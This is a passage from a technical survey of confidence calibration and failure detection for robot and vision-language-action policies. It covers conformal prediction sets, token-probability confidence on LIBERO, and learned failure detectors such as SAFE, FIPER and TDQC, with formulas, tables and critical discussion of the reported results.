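The method needed less human effort than two alternatives. In HG-DAgger, a person watches the robot and intervenes at will, and in EnsembleDAgger, the robot requests intervention when several copies of the policy disagree. Yuan and colleagues measured the average share of time steps in each attempt that required intervention. For the cup, this was 0.06 with their method, 0.10 with HG-DAgger and 0.16 with EnsembleDAgger. For the block, it was 0.05, 0.06 and 0.26, respectively. They count a question as one time step, reasoning that talking is easier than moving the arm. Questions therefore add little to the total, so the comparison understates the burden on someone whom the robot keeps interrupting.

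The guarantee now accounts for what the policy can do, but it depends on the new assumptions that the world model's predictions and the VLM's descriptions of them are correct. If the world model shows the block going in when it would really jam, the set can contain the apparently correct option and the robot will still fail. Success rates for the block and the nut stayed below 85% even after the corrections, and the researchers attribute this to the difficulty of predicting precise contact between objects. They leave uncertainty in the world model for later work.

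### Episode-normalized conformal prediction for navigation

A robot that follows directions through a building may make many more decisions than one that sorts three toys, and the number varies from route to route. Feliren, Asyhari and Saputra (2026) adapt conformal prediction to this task in *ENCP* (episode-normalized conformal prediction). At each point on a route, a navigation policy chooses the next viewpoint or decides to stop. ENCP gives each route a single score, the highest that any correct action on it receives, so that long and short routes count equally. This is another form of KnowNo's lowest-confidence rule.

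The "normalized" part adjusts the score for how certain the policy is at each step. For a basic score s, such as one minus the confidence in an action, ENCP uses

s / (2 − p_max),

where p_max is the policy's highest probability for any action at that step. Dividing by a larger number when p_max is low makes it easier for other actions to enter the set, so the robot considers more options when it has no clear favourite.

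Feliren and colleagues compared this with pooling all the steps and treating them as independent calibration cases. They calibrated on buildings from the policies' training data and tested on new ones. With a target of 90% and a policy called DUET, the pooled method's sets included the correct action at 85.4% of steps and averaged 2.6 actions. ENCP's sets included it at 96.5% of steps but averaged 6.7 actions. A set that large shows that the robot is unsure but gives it little guidance on where to go.

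DUET reached its destination on 71.2% of routes without help. When it asked for simulated help only if the set contained more than 15 actions, success rose to 76.9% at an ask rate of 6.4%. Lowering the threshold to eight actions raised success to 91.1% at an ask rate of 32.3%, and lowering it to one raised success to 98.8% at an ask rate of 68.7%. These are upper estimates of what a person could contribute, because the simulator had complete information about the building and the goal and made no mistakes.

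The experiments also directly test exchangeability. When the researchers mixed routes from the same pool of buildings and split them at random, the share of routes on which every set contained the correct action was within 0.2 percentage points of the target on average. When they calibrated on familiar buildings and tested on unfamiliar ones, that share fell below the target for all but one combination of policy and dataset. The average over individual steps stayed above the target in the unfamiliar buildings, but this doesn't ensure that the robot completes its route, because it can get lost after one wrong turn.

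## Action probabilities of robot policies as a measure of confidence

KnowNo and ENCP choose from a short list of options at each decision. A VLA such as OpenVLA instead generates a new motor command several times a second and gives each one a probability. Zollo and Zemel tested whether these action probabilities can serve as the robot's confidence that it will complete its task. The first version of their study, posted in 2025, covered only OpenVLA. They have since added three more models, and the wider test weakened some of the original findings.

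### Seven tokens for each movement

OpenVLA generates seven tokens at every step. According to *SCALE* (2026), three move the gripper along the x, y and z axes, three rotate it (roll, pitch and yaw), and the last opens or closes it.

Robot movements are continuous, but a language model can only choose from a fixed set of tokens, so OpenVLA divides each dimension of movement into 256 bins. *What Can RL Bring to VLA Generalization?* (2025) explains that the bins evenly split the range between the 1st and 99th percentiles of the movements in the training data. Leaving out the extremes keeps a few unusually large movements from widening every bin. Llama 2, the underlying language model, had only 100 spare tokens, so *OpenVLA* (2024) overwrote the model's 256 least-used tokens with tokens for the bins.

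For each dimension d, the model computes a probability for every bin k and chooses the most likely one. Zollo and Zemel take the seven winning probabilities and average them:

cₜ = (1/7) Σ_d maxₖ p(bin k in dimension d at step t).

Suppose the most probable bins for x, y and z have probabilities of 0.90, 0.80 and 0.85, those for the three rotations have 0.95 each, and the one for the gripper has 1.00. The confidence is the average, 6.40 / 7 = 0.91. Averaging keeps the score from falling just because a robot has more joints to control, as it would if the probabilities were multiplied.

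### Why a sure movement may not mean success

The average action probability measures how certain the policy is of its next movement. OpenVLA learned to predict the next action in recorded demonstrations, and its training objective does not include whether an attempt succeeds.

There is still some reason to expect action probabilities to be higher when the action will succeed. If the scene resembles many demonstrations in which people made the same movement, the model puts most of its probability on one bin, and the movement will probably work. In an unfamiliar scene, the probability is more likely to be spread across several bins.

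But the probability can also spread out when there is no danger. An arm may be able to pass an obstacle on either side, or the probability may be split between two neighbouring bins that differ by less than half a percent of the range. The randomly opening gripper that Francis-Meretzki and colleagues describe is another harmless source of uncertainty. A policy may also assign high probability to one movement when the task can no longer succeed, for example after the robot has pushed a cup out of reach.

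### The test on LIBERO

Zollo and Zemel ran their experiments on four groups of tasks, called suites, from LIBERO, a simulated benchmark in which a robot arm carries out written instructions. Spatial varies the position of a bowl the robot must pick up, Object varies the item, and Goal varies what the robot must do. The fourth suite, LIBERO-10, contains longer tasks, such as putting a tin of soup and a tin of tomato sauce in a basket. Each suite has ten tasks with 50 starting arrangements each, for a total of 500 trials per suite.

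They tested OpenVLA, MolmoAct, UniVLA and NORA on all four suites, and two compressed versions of OpenVLA, with 8 and 4 bits per weight, on three of them, for a total of 22 combinations. All four models produce tokens, but the tokens represent different things. In OpenVLA and MolmoAct, each token belongs to a single dimension of movement. UniVLA generates four codes that jointly determine the whole movement, and NORA compresses a short series of movements into tokens that mix the dimensions.

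The main tests measure the policy's confidence at the first step, before the robot moves. This is the safest time to call for help, but the policy has only one view of the scene and no evidence of how the attempt is going.

### Success rate and calibration

Zollo and Zemel originally concluded that policies that succeed more often are also better calibrated. The 22 combinations strongly support this for the Brier score, which has a correlation of 0.99 with the error rate. For ECE the correlation is 0.64, and it drops to 0.30 when OpenVLA on LIBERO-10, by far the worst result, is excluded.

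The table shows eight of the combinations. The last column gives the Brier score of a constant equal to the suite's success rate.

| Model and suite | Success rate | ECE | Brier score | Brier score of the constant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, LIBERO-10 | 53.2% | 0.381 | 0.398 | 0.249 |
| OpenVLA, Goal | 75.8% | 0.151 | 0.207 | 0.183 |
| OpenVLA, Object | 88.0% | 0.060 | 0.108 | 0.106 |
| MolmoAct, LIBERO-10 | 77.2% | 0.175 | 0.205 | 0.176 |
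| MolmoAct, Object | 93.6% | 0.046 | 0.062 | 0.060 |
| NORA, LIBERO-10 | 67.4% | 0.184 | 0.260 | 0.220 |
| NORA, Object | 96.0% | 0.210 | 0.090 | 0.038 |
| UniVLA, Spatial | 97.2% | 0.162 | 0.064 | 0.027 |

NORA on Object and UniVLA on Spatial are exceptions to the pattern for ECE. NORA failed only 4% of the Object trials, so overconfidence can account for at most 0.04 of its ECE of 0.210. The rest is underconfidence, since NORA succeeded much more often than its token probabilities indicated. The same reasoning applies to UniVLA.

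OpenVLA has the opposite problem, overconfidence, on hard tasks. If its ECE comes entirely from overconfidence, its average confidence was about 0.91 on both Goal, where it succeeded in 76% of trials, and LIBERO-10, where it succeeded in 53%. Its ECE would then be low on Object mainly because its success rate there happens to be close to 0.91.

The near-perfect correlation for the Brier score is also less impressive than it looks, because the score improves with the success rate even if the confidence contains no information about individual trials. For example, a constant confidence equal to the success rate scores 0.25 when half the trials succeed and about 0.05 when 95% do. In all 22 combinations, the token probabilities had a worse Brier score than this constant. The comparison slightly favors the constant, because it uses the test outcomes and the raw probabilities have not been recalibrated.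 However, Zollo and Zemel also replaced each trial's confidence with the model's average confidence for the suite, which does not use the outcomes, and the Brier scores generally changed little. Most of the calibration measured before the first movement therefore reflects how close a model's average confidence is to its average success rate.

Using the highest token probability instead of the average gives a confidence score that is almost always near 1. UniVLA succeeds in about 96% of its trials, so this nearly constant score had an average ECE of 0.049 on that model, compared with 0.123 for the average probability. Its negative log-likelihood was twice as high, however, because the score was also near 1 in the trials that failed. Using the lowest token probability gave the best ECE for MolmoAct and the worst for NORA and UniVLA. Across all four models, the average probability did best,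 though only slightly better than the geometric mean.

### Confidence during the attempt

A robot often has time to gather information before it can do any damage. For example, an arm that has to lift a wine glass can first move above it and take another look. Zollo and Zemel therefore measured OpenVLA's calibration at 100 points in each attempt, from 0% to 99% of the way through.

ECE and the Brier score improved sharply until about halfway through a task, then levelled off or got worse. The difference in average confidence between successful and failed attempts also tended to be largest around the middle. By then the camera images show how the gripper and the objects are interacting, and an awkward approach may make the next movement uncertain. Later, the policy's confidence in its next movement can be high even after a mistake that it cannot undo, so confidence no longer follows the chance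 of success. Zollo and Zemel also suggest that different dimensions matter in different phases of a task.

They also tried averaging the confidence over time. Averaging over the last five steps improved the Brier score around the middle of the attempt. Averaging over all steps so far improved the Brier score throughout and was fairly good at giving failed attempts lower confidence, but it usually made ECE worse. This longer average squeezed the values into a narrow, overconfident range, which recalibration could in principle correct.

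A robot could not use the halfway point directly, because it does not know in advance how long an attempt will last. A successful attempt ends when the task is done, while a failed one may continue until the time limit. The halfway point of a failed attempt can therefore come much later than that of a successful one, and the failure may already have happened by then.

Zollo and Zemel illustrate how a monitor might use these changes in a task with the instruction "put the wine bottle on the rack". Their rule stops the robot if its confidence is in the lowest tenth for that stage of the task and the gripper is touching an object or within a few inches of one. In one episode, confidence dipped just below the threshold as the robot gripped the bottle, recovered on the way to the rack, then fell quickly as the robot set the bottle down, failing to place it securely. In another, confidence started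 below the threshold but rose before the robot reached anything. That attempt succeeded, so a rule based only on the first step would have stopped it needlessly.

These are selected examples, and the researchers also show cases where confidence fell during a grasp but the attempt succeeded. They did not build a system to detect nearby objects, and they do not report how many failures the rule would prevent or how often it would interrupt a successful attempt.

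### Averaging over rephrased instructions

"Pick up the black bowl" and "lift the black bowl" ask for the same thing, but a VLA may respond with different probabilities. Zollo and Zemel treat this as noise and average it out, in much the same way that a deep ensemble averages several networks:

1. A language model, GPT-4o-mini, writes 20 rephrasings of the instruction without changing its meaning.
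2. The policy receives the first camera image with each rephrasing in turn and computes its average token probability.
3. The mean of the 20 values becomes the confidence.
4. The robot carries out the original instruction, and its success or failure is the outcome to compare with that confidence.

| Model and suite | ECE with the original wording | ECE with 20 rephrasings |
|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, Spatial | 0.088 | 0.052 |
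| OpenVLA, Object | 0.060 | 0.036 |
| OpenVLA, Goal | 0.151 | 0.116 |
| NORA, Spatial | 0.099 | 0.092 |
| UniVLA, Spatial | 0.162 | 0.157 |
| MolmoAct, Spatial | 0.113 | 0.114 |

For OpenVLA, the method cut ECE by 40% on Spatial and Object and by 24% on Goal. The compressed versions improved by 10% to 29%. More rephrasings generally worked better, and the benefit did not depend on the exact request given to GPT-4o-mini. The three newer models, tested only on Spatial, improved much less, and MolmoAct's ECE rose very slightly.

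The Brier score improved by only a few percent. On Spatial, OpenVLA's score fell from 0.150 to 0.145, which is still worse than the 0.142 that a constant confidence would get. Rephrasing therefore brought the average confidence closer to the success rate but did little to identify which trials would fail.

The rephrasings also change the movement the policy predicts. Zollo and Zemel compared OpenVLA's first movement under the original wording with that under each rephrasing. The gripper command matched more than 99% of the time, but all six other dimensions matched in only 10% to 43% of cases, depending on the suite. The average difference was small, about three to six bins, but it means the ensemble partly measures confidence in movements that the robot doesn't make.

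Huang, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *VLAConf*, re-tested the method on OpenVLA-OFT, a variant of OpenVLA, to compare it with their own. They recalibrated its output with Platt scaling and measured an ECE of 0.036 before the robot moved, averaged over Spatial, Object and Goal. The Brier score was 0.170, barely better than the 0.173 from always predicting the average success rate. Huang and colleagues explain that the scores cluster near the success rate, so ECE is low but the scores barely distinguish successes from failures.

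In the re-test, Huang and colleagues also measured a delay of 713 milliseconds per estimate, about 11 times as long as a single reading of the token probabilities takes. Zollo and Zemel expect almost no delay, because a processor can handle all the rephrasings in one batch. A 713-millisecond delay may be acceptable once before the robot starts, but not at every step.

Huang and colleagues also tested the ensemble on two altered versions of LIBERO, with changes to features such as layout, camera position and lighting. The robot succeeded in only 51% and 34% of the trials, yet the ECEs were 0.026 and 0.036. However, they fitted a new Platt correction for each version, so the result doesn't show that confidence calibrated in familiar surroundings would remain accurate in new ones.

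### A separate correction for each dimension

Ordinary Platt scaling fits one correction to the average of the seven token probabilities. Zollo and Zemel suspected that this was too coarse, because the action dimensions behave differently. For example, nearly every demonstration includes opening or closing the gripper, while a large rotation of the wrist may be rare. ECE, measured separately for each dimension, differed by a factor of up to two, and no dimension was consistently the best or worst.

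Action-wise Platt scaling corrects each probability before averaging. For each dimension, it uses calibration trials with known outcomes to fit a slope α_d and an offset β_d. The corrected confidence is

c̃ₜ = (1/7) Σ_d σ(α_d · p_d + β_d),

where p_d is the probability of the chosen bin in dimension d and σ is the same S-shaped function as in ordinary Platt scaling. Suppose the gripper's probability is 0.99 whether or not the robot later succeeds. A suitable fit gives it a slope near zero and an offset that turns it into roughly the average success rate, so it no longer inflates the total. A dimension whose probability really does fall before failures can keep a steep slope.

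Unlike a single Platt correction with a positive slope, the seven corrections can also change the order of the trials, because they give some dimensions more influence than others.

Zollo and Zemel tested the method on OpenVLA and MolmoAct by randomly splitting the trials into calibration and test sets 1,000 times. The method had a consistently lower ECE than ordinary Platt scaling and the other corrections they tried, by almost 20% in some cases. The repeated splits show that the result does not depend on one lucky split, but they all reuse the same trials, so they are weaker evidence than 1,000 new sets of trials would be. The method needs tokens that belong to particular dimensions, so it does not work with UniVLA or NORA.

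### Short spikes in a long attempt

Confidence measured before the robot first moves cannot reflect a grasp that slips ten seconds later. A monitor that follows the whole attempt could, but it has to combine hundreds of readings into one score. Tang, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Shifting Uncertainty to Critical Moments* that the usual method, taking the mean, obscures the readings from critical moments.

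The entropy of each token's probabilities is one measure of a robot policy's uncertainty, but averaging it over an attempt can hide a short period of high uncertainty. For example, if a failed attempt of 300 steps has an entropy of 3.0 at the 20 steps in which the robot fumbles the object and 0.5 at the other 280, its mean is 0.67. A successful attempt with a harmless entropy of 0.8 throughout has a higher mean, so it looks riskier than the failed one.

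Taking the single highest reading does not solve the problem. Tang and colleagues tried this and found that it did worse than the mean, because successful attempts also contain very brief spikes. Their method looks for uncertainty that lasts:

1. It averages the entropy over a sliding window of steps and keeps the highest window. With a window of 50 steps, the failed attempt in the example scores 1.5 and the successful one 0.8.
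2. It gives more or less weight to the entropy in a dimension whenever the movement there reverses direction from one step to the next, since shaking may be a sign of trouble.
3. It gives each of the seven dimensions its own weight. An automatic search on half of the attempts chooses these weights, the window length and the weight on reversals to maximise AUROC.

The researchers tested it on OpenVLA using the other half of the attempts. The table gives AUROC for distinguishing failures from successes.

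| Score | Spatial | Object | Goal | LIBERO-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean over the attempt | 0.845 | 0.542 | 0.641 | 0.468 |
| Highest window | 0.908 | 0.765 | 0.837 | 0.699 |
| With extra weight on reversals | 0.919 | 0.772 | 0.841 | 0.738 |
| With searched weights for everything | 0.936 | 0.793 | 0.811 | 0.838 |

Most of the improvement came from the sliding window. On LIBERO-10, the best windows lasted roughly 2.5 to 4.5 seconds, about as long as a single action such as a grasp. The mean did worst on this suite, where the tasks are longest and a spike has the least effect on the average.

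The evidence for the other two steps is more mixed. For Object and Goal, the search gave reversals far less weight than steady movement, though the theory about shaking predicts the opposite. The searched weights also gave a lower AUROC on Goal than the simpler version. But the search gave the gripper the highest permitted weight in all four suites, which makes sense if many failures begin with a bad grasp. The settings found on Spatial also worked on the other suites without adjustment, with AUROCs of 0.780 on Object, 0.819 on Goal and 0.715 on LIBERO-10.

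Part of the gain may come from the length of the attempts. If failed attempts run until the time limit, they contain more windows than successful ones and so have more chances to produce a high maximum. Testing every attempt after the same number of steps would remove this advantage and show how early the warning comes. A developer would also have to recalibrate the score to use it as a probability. A better ranking does not guarantee better decisions at a fixed threshold. On Object, the full method raised AUROC from 0.542 to 0.793, but accuracy in predicting success or failure fell from 74% to 69%.

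*CalVLA* (Godwin, 2026) also found that OpenVLA's raw probabilities are no better than chance on LIBERO-10, with an AUROC of 0.45. Training the policy on the outcomes of its own attempts raised the AUROC to 0.73, while its success rate fell from 58% to 55%. SAFE and TDQC also learn from outcomes but leave the policy unchanged.

Other evidence is more favourable to the raw probabilities. *Trust Your Instincts* (Chen, Yuan et al., 2026) examined 2,000 attempts by OpenVLA-OFT and found that those with higher average log-probability were more likely to succeed. This is compatible with the results above, since even the plain mean had an AUROC of 0.845 on Spatial. The correlation may also reflect task difficulty. If the policy is more confident on easy tasks, confidence will correlate with success across tasks even if it cannot separate good from bad attempts at the same task. The paper uses the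 most confident attempts as examples for further training, but it found that confidence alone did not work well enough as a reward.

### Simulated tasks and physical robots

Zollo and Zemel's four models had all been fine-tuned on LIBERO's tasks, so the tests took place mostly in familiar conditions. Even in such conditions, results can vary between laboratories. OpenVLA succeeded in 88% of the Object trials in Zollo and Zemel's study but 68% in Tang and colleagues'. Confidence calibrated to the first success rate would be about 20 percentage points too high for the second.

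*INSIGHT* (Karli, Shangguan and Fitzgerald, 2025) used token probabilities to decide whether a robot needed help. The robot was a physical arm in a toy kitchen, where it lifted vegetables and put a pot in the sink. It ran π0-FAST, a version of π0 that generates tokens. For each token, *INSIGHT* recorded the entropy, the log-probability and estimates of aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty. A small network made this decision from the sequence of these values.

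A fixed threshold on entropy triggered calls for help at 12% of the steps in failed attempts and 3% of those in successful ones, compared with 47% and 5% for the network. To train the network, a person had to label whether the movement at each step contributed to the task. When it was trained only on whether whole attempts succeeded, the rates fell to 11% in failed attempts and 1% in successful ones. The sequence of token probabilities therefore contains information that a simple threshold misses, but extracting it required detailed labels. Flow-matching policies such as the original π0 have no token probabilities, so they need other estimates of confidence.

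## SAFE and TDQC, two detectors that learn to predict failure

SAFE is a failure detector that reads the numbers a VLA computes internally just before it outputs a movement. Flow-matching policies such as π0 have no token probabilities, but they do compute these internal numbers, so SAFE works with them too. Gu, Ju and colleagues (2025) trained SAFE on successful and failed rollouts and tested it on tasks outside its training data. TDQC (temporal-difference Q-based calibration; Francis-Meretzki and colleagues, 2026) trains similar networks differently so that they output a probability of success.

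### Reading a policy's internal features

The final layer of a VLA produces long vectors of numbers, called features, which the model then converts into tokens or motion. Gu and colleagues recorded these features while π0-FAST attempted the ten long tasks of LIBERO-10, then plotted them in two dimensions, keeping similar vectors close together. Features from failing attempts at different tasks landed in the same region, which the researchers call the "failure zone". In one attempt, the features moved into this region after the robot dropped a pot halfway through.

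The maps for other models were less tidy. OpenVLA's failures formed many small clusters because the robot tended to freeze or shake in different positions. The map for a physical robot showed no clear separation between successes and failures.

SAFE first combines the features at each step into a single vector eₜ, for example by averaging them. A small network then turns the vectors into a failure score. In the version called SAFE-MLP, a two-layer network g looks at one step at a time and gives it a value between 0 and 1. The score is the running total of these values:

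sₜ = Σ σ(g(e_τ)), summed over the steps τ up to t.

With y = 1 for a failed rollout and 0 for a successful one, the training loss is

L = Σᵢ [yᵢ Σₜ (t − sₜ) + (1 − yᵢ) Σₜ sₜ].

The loss pushes the score at step t towards its maximum, t, for failed rollouts and towards zero for successful ones. The other version, SAFE-LSTM, uses a recurrent network, which keeps a memory of earlier steps. Its score stays between 0 and 1, and it is trained to minimise the negative log-likelihood of the final outcome at every step. Training either version usually takes less than a minute and requires labels for whether each rollout succeeded, but not for when it went wrong.

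Neither score is a calibrated probability. After 100 steps, SAFE-MLP's total can be anywhere between 0 and 100. SAFE-LSTM's score stays between 0 and 1, but Gu and colleagues weight the training loss so that failures and successes count equally. This pulls the score towards the value it would have if half of all rollouts failed, which is too high for a robot that usually succeeds.

### A threshold that changes during the attempt

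Failure scores tend to rise and fall during a normal attempt, so a fixed threshold may be too strict at one stage and too lax at another. SAFE uses a functional conformal band, which sets a separate threshold for every step. It extends the conformal prediction used by KnowNo, the planner that asks for help, to a score that varies over time. The method needs only successful rollouts for calibration and divides them into two groups, A and B:

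1. At each step, compute the average score μₜ in group A and a width wₜ, the largest distance from that average after discarding the most extreme rollouts.
2. For each rollout in group B, find its worst moment, D = maxₜ (sₜ − μₜ) / wₜ.
3. Choose an acceptable false-alarm rate α, and find the value h that a share 1 − α of the D values do not exceed, with a small correction for sample size.
4. Set the threshold at each step to δₜ = μₜ + h·wₜ.

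Suppose h is 1.5. At step 50 the average score is 0.2 and the width is 0.1, so the threshold is 0.35. At step 200, when the robot is placing an object, the average is 0.3 and the width is 0.2, so the threshold is 0.6. A score of 0.4 would raise an alarm at step 50 but not at step 200.

The guarantee covers the whole rollout because each rollout in group B contributes only its worst step. If a new successful rollout is exchangeable with the calibration rollouts, the chance that it ever triggers an alarm is at most α.

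The band does not guarantee that the detector will catch failures. A detector that always output zero would never raise an alarm, so it would meet the band's guarantee and miss every failure. Römer, Kobras and colleagues (2025), in *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies*, state this limit for their own detector and note that a guarantee about failures would require examples of failures.

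The guarantee on false alarms can also fail on new tasks. Gu and colleagues set the band on tasks from the training data and tested it on others. The share of successful rollouts without an alarm was close to the guaranteed level on two of their five benchmarks and below it on the other three.

### How many alarms are real

Suppose a robot succeeds in 950 of 1,000 attempts, and the detector raises a false alarm in 5% of the successful attempts and detects 70% of the failures. On average, that gives 47.5 false alarms and 35 real ones, so only about 42% of the alarms (35 / 82.5) are real. The detector also misses 15 failures.

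In general, with a failure rate π, a detection rate d and a false-alarm rate α,

P(failure | alarm) = πd / (πd + (1 − π)α).

Gu and colleagues write that an alarm indicates failure with "nominal confidence 1 − α", and Francis-Meretzki and colleagues use the same phrase. In this example 1 − α is 95%, more than double the actual probability that an alarm is real. On a weaker robot that failed half of the 1,000 attempts, the same detector would raise 350 real alarms and 25 false ones, so 93% of its alarms would be real. Many tests of failure detectors use policies that fail about half the time, so a detector's alarms will be less reliable on a robot good enough to sell than they were in those tests.

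An alarm that is right 42% of the time can still be useful. The estimated chance of failure starts at 5%, rises to 42% with an alarm, and falls to 1.6% without one. At 42%, pausing to ask a person may be reasonable, but abandoning the task would stop more attempts that would have succeeded than attempts that would have failed. For 90% of alarms to be correct at the same detection rate, the developer would have to cut the false-alarm rate to about 0.4%. The band would then need roughly 240 successful rollouts in group B alone, because with fewer the method can only set the threshold to infinity.

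### Does an unfamiliar scene mean failure?

SAFE needs failed rollouts for training, and these can be expensive or dangerous to collect. *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?* (Xu, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) argues that a detector should not depend on failed rollouts, because a robot can fail in more ways than anyone can list. In the paper's example, one policy for putting a square on a peg sometimes dropped the square, sometimes left it tilted, and sometimes never picked it up. A detector trained on some of these failures might miss the others. The paper's method, FAIL-Detect, therefore learns only from successful rollouts and treats a large departure from them as a sign of failure.

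Two of the scores they tried worked best, logpZO and random network distillation (RND). LogpZO uses a flow-matching network trained to turn observations from successful attempts into random noise with a standard normal distribution. The score is the squared length of the resulting noise vector, which tends to be unusually large for unfamiliar observations. RND trains one network to reproduce the outputs of another, which has fixed random weights, on data from successful attempts. The score is the size of the trained network's error, which is larger on unfamiliar data.

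Xu and colleagues measured balanced accuracy, the average of the share of failures detected and the share of successes not flagged. Guessing gives 50%. With the best-performing score selected for each setting, FAIL-Detect averaged about 76% in simulation and 74% on physical robots. These figures are somewhat optimistic, since a developer would have to choose the score before seeing the results.

They also compared it with STAC, an earlier method. Many policies plan several movements ahead, carry out the first few and then plan again, so consecutive plans overlap in time. STAC measures how much the plans differ where they overlap. It samples 256 plans at each step, which took 1.45 seconds on the researchers' hardware, compared with about 0.04 seconds for LogpZO. In nearly all the simulated tests, STAC's average detection time was later than the time a successful attempt took.

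Tests in altered scenes showed a weakness of learning only from successes. The researchers set the band in familiar scenes, then gave the robot a crumpled towel next to a blue spatula, or a green towel when it had practised with white and grey ones. Most of the scores did worse, and some flagged almost every attempt, including the successful ones. Xu and colleagues suggest that some of these successes were slow or jerky enough to justify an alarm. Recalibrating on successes from the altered scenes helped, but a robot that has just arrived in a new home has no successes there to recalibrate on.

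Gu and colleagues consider the approach too restrictive for VLAs, which regularly receive instructions outside their training data and can often carry them out. FIPER, Römer and colleagues' detector, addresses this problem without using data from failures. It raises an alarm only when the scene is unfamiliar and the policy is also uncertain about what to do. It measures familiarity by applying RND to the policy's internal representation of the scene, and uncertainty by sampling a batch of plans and calculating the entropy of the gripper's planned positions.

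Entropy works better here than variance. If half the plans pass an obstacle on the left and half on the right, the positions vary widely, but the entropy is low because they form two tight groups. Entropy is high when the plans scatter in all directions. FIPER also adds up both scores over a short window, so one odd camera image is less likely to trigger an alarm.

Römer and colleagues tested FIPER on three simulated tasks and two physical ones (folding a rope into a pretzel shape and pushing a chair). Its balanced accuracy averaged 0.78, compared with 0.69 for LogpZO and 0.68 for STAC. It detected 91% of failures and wrongly flagged 35% of successes. When either signal alone could raise the alarm, it detected every failure but flagged 95% of successes.

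The guarantee on false alarms does not apply to these results, because they use a simpler threshold for each step. It does apply to FIPER with a functional conformal band, since an alarm that requires two signals cannot occur more often than either signal. With the band, balanced accuracy was still 0.78, but FIPER detected only 72% of failures and took longer to detect them. It also flagged 16% of successes, although the settings were meant to limit this to between 1% and 10%. This is probably because the tests included altered scenes, where the guarantee does not hold.

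Unfamiliarity is therefore evidence of failure, but the strength of that evidence depends on the policy. FAIL-Detect and FIPER monitored policies trained for a single task, which are unlikely to succeed in a scene unlike their demonstrations. A policy trained on thousands of scenes is more likely to succeed in an unfamiliar one.

### SAFE on unseen tasks

Gu and colleagues compared SAFE with other detectors on VLAs. For each test on LIBERO-10, they trained on seven tasks and held out three. They also used SimplerEnv, which simulates two real robot set-ups with four tasks each, and held out one task per robot. Failed attempts last longer than successful ones, so to keep duration from affecting the results, they judged every attempt at a LIBERO task at the step where the shortest one ended.

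The table gives AUROC on the unseen tasks, averaged over three random selections of held-out tasks. The π0 model on SimplerEnv is an independent reproduction. "Nearest neighbours" compares the current features with stored features from successful and failed attempts, without training a network.

| Score | OpenVLA, LIBERO-10 | π0-FAST, LIBERO-10 | π0, LIBERO-10 | π0, SimplerEnv | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
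| SAFE-MLP | 0.735 | 0.804 | 0.733 | 0.848 | 0.780 |
| SAFE-LSTM | 0.725 | 0.845 | 0.711 | 0.801 | 0.770 |
| Nearest neighbours | 0.695 | 0.846 | 0.703 | 0.713 | 0.739 |
| LogpZO | 0.529 | 0.831 | 0.732 | 0.747 | 0.710 |
| STAC, 10 samples | – | 0.853 | 0.479 | 0.622 | 0.651 |
| Average token probability | 0.516 | 0.580 | – | – | 0.548 |

SAFE-MLP has the best average, but its lead over LogpZO comes from OpenVLA and SimplerEnv. LogpZO does as well as SAFE-MLP or slightly better on the other two benchmarks. The results also vary a lot with the choice of unseen tasks. For π0 on LIBERO-10, SAFE-MLP's AUROC has a standard deviation of 0.12.

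In the table, SAFE generalised better than LogpZO from the same data. Gu and colleagues trained one LogpZO model on successes and another on failures, then used the difference between the two scores. Because both detectors learned from failures, the comparison does not settle whether a detector needs to train on them.

Gu and colleagues also tested a physical robot, a Franka arm running π0-FAST, collecting 30 successes and 30 failures for each of 13 tasks, such as closing a drawer, pressing a button and unfolding a cloth. SAFE-MLP had an AUROC of 0.868 on the ten tasks used in training but only 0.642 on the three unseen tasks. This was still the best result on unseen tasks, where LogpZO scored 0.522 and average token probability 0.473. The researchers suggest that failures in such varied tasks have less in common, which would also explain why the map of features showed no clear failure zone.

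SAFE adds less than a millisecond per step, under 1% of the time that π0 or π0-FAST takes to choose a movement. Sampling ten plans, as several of the other detectors do, made π0 take about one and a half times as long and π0-FAST more than twice as long.

It can also give very early warnings. For π0-FAST on LIBERO-10, it flagged about 40% of the failures after the first step. The robot has hardly moved by then, so the detector must be predicting failure from the instruction or the starting scene rather than responding to a mistake.

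### The sequential Brier score and the value function

To train a detector that outputs a probability of success, Francis-Meretzki and colleagues start from a measure of how good such a probability is at each moment of an attempt. Let hₜ be everything the detector has observed up to step t, f(hₜ) its confidence in success, and Y the final outcome. The sequential Brier score is

BS(t) = E[(f(hₜ) − Y)²].

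Like the ordinary Brier score, it is lowest when the system reports the true probability. The best possible confidence is therefore the share of successes among all attempts with the same history hₜ:

f(hₜ) = P(Y = 1 | hₜ).

In reinforcement learning, a policy's value function is the expected total reward from the current point onwards if the policy keeps acting as it does now. If the only reward is 1 for success at the end, the expected reward is 1 × P(success) + 0 × P(failure), which is the probability of success. The confidence with the lowest sequential Brier score is therefore the policy's value function, and developers can estimate it with decades-old reinforcement learning methods.

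The value depends on the policy. When a cup is near the edge of a table, a skilled policy may have a 95% chance of success and a clumsy one 40%. A developer who retrains the policy therefore has to retrain the detector too.

### Passing the outcome back through the steps

The obvious way to train f is to label every step of a successful rollout 1 and every step of a failed one 0. SAFE-LSTM does this. TDQC uses temporal-difference learning instead, in which each step learns from the estimate at the next step and only the last one learns directly from the outcome y. For a rollout of T steps, the loss is

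G = Σₜ (f(hₜ) − f⁻(hₜ₊₁))² + (f(h_T) − y)²,

where the sum runs from step 1 to step T − 1. The symbol f⁻ stands for an older copy of the network, which the training program updates only at intervals so that the targets stay still for a while.

Suppose the network starts with a confidence of 0.5 at all three steps of a successful rollout. At first, only the third step has a target other than 0.5, so only its confidence changes, moving towards 1. After the copy updates, the second step's confidence moves towards the third's new value, and later the first step's confidence moves towards the second's. Over many rounds, the outcome comes to affect the confidence at the first step.

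This indirect method can make better use of limited data. Suppose ten rollouts all reach a firm grasp on a cup. Nine succeed, and one fails because the cup later slips. The failed rollout is also the only one that began with the cup on its side. Labelling every step with the final outcome would teach the network that a cup on its side means certain failure. Temporal-difference learning gives that starting scene a value of about 0.9, because it led to a firm grasp and nine of the ten firm grasps led to success. The disadvantage is that errors also spread to earlier steps. If the network overrates firm grasps, it will also overrate every scene that leads to one.

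### Can action probabilities predict failure after all?

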